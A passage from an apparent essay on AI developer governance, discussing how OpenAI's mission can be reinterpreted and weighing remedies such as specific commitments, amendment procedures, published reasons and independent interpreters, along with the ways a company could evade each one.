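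Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, gave an example of successful dissent. At a staff meeting in 2018, he told Musk that racing to build AGI was unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. His colleagues later gave him a golden jackass trophy. By 2026 Achiam held more than $10 million in OpenAI equity and testified that the company was firmly dedicated to its mission. He may well be right, but his equity gives him a financial incentive to believe it.

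Employees can therefore warn others more reliably than they can judge a dispute. Even their warnings depend on the company keeping the people whose job is to notice problems. The *OpenAI Report Card*, by critics of the company, counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in about two years, the last shortly before the Hugging Face attack.

### Remedies and what each would block

Critics and scholars have proposed several ways to make a mission bind the people who carry it out. Each prevents a different kind of capture but leaves another possible.

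| Remedy | What it would block | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific commitments | Stretching a thin mission to cover almost anything | Withdraw the commitment |
| A costly amendment procedure | Convenient rewording | Keep the text and reinterpret it |
| Published reasons for each reinterpretation | Unexamined self-serving readings | Publish plausible reasons that it doesn't believe |
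| An interpreter with no stake | Insiders judging their own case | Withhold information or ignore the ruling |

Specific commitments can be useful if some law applies to them, even though Google abandoned its weapons pledge. California's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring and secure testing. Those assurances were never part of OpenAI's mission, but they were specific enough for the state to call them misleading. Companies may respond by promising less.

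OpenAI already has a difficult amendment procedure. The company needs the charity's written approval to change its stated public benefit, and the charity has to notify California first. This procedure would have made some of the changes in the old tax returns harder. It would not have prevented OpenAI's shift from treating products as a way to fund the mission to treating them as a way to fulfil it, because that shift required no new text. Making amendments harder could even encourage reinterpretation, as the easier way to change course. The procedure is most useful for the few clauses that should stay the same as technology changes, such as a rule that no single person may control AGI.

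Publishing reasons would help with reinterpretation directly. Because OpenAI published its reasons for the December 2024 plan, outsiders could later notice that the plan had gone further than investors required. A stronger rule would require a developer to publish its reasons before it acts, state what evidence would change its mind, and include the best argument against its own reading of the mission, much as some students in the bargaining experiments had to do. That might reduce self-serving readings as well as expose them. It would do less against pretext, since a developer can write a persuasive memorandum that hides its real reasons, but a court could at least compare the memorandum with private notes.

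The strongest option is an interpreter with no stake in the outcome, because this removes the conflict of interest and keeps the developer from judging its own case. Ebrahim offers two precedents in Claims Journal. When the health insurer Health Net became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a separate foundation, which gained majority control. The Philadelphia Inquirer is a public benefit corporation that belongs to a nonprofit institute. Neither had to raise nearly as much money as frontier AI requires, so investors might refuse similar terms from a developer. OpenAI could still make its charity more independent of the company without transferring 80% of its equity, by appointing charity directors who don't sit on the company's board.

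OpenAI's 2023 board shows that having no stake in a developer isn't enough. Most of the directors could not own shares in the company, but they still failed, because they couldn't trust the information they received and because employees and Microsoft could undo their decision. An independent interpreter would need its own staff, direct access to test results and incident reports, and someone else who could enforce its rulings. Kolter's right to attend the company's board meetings and receive its papers gives him some access to information. Attorneys general could enforce the rulings if the memorandum also covered reinterpretations.

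Developers have also consulted the public. Anthropic once had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for Claude. Cohen and Suzor doubt that such exercises give the public much power, because the company chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. The exercises also leave out most of the people the mission is supposed to benefit. They might work better if an independent body chose the questions and the developer had to explain publicly why it rejected an answer.

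Independent interpreters can also be wrong. A body set up in 2015 to enforce OpenAI's founding announcement might have insisted that OpenAI publish the full version of every later model, and the text would have supported that demand. Such a body would need permission to let a developer change course for good reasons, and that permission would also be open to interpretation.
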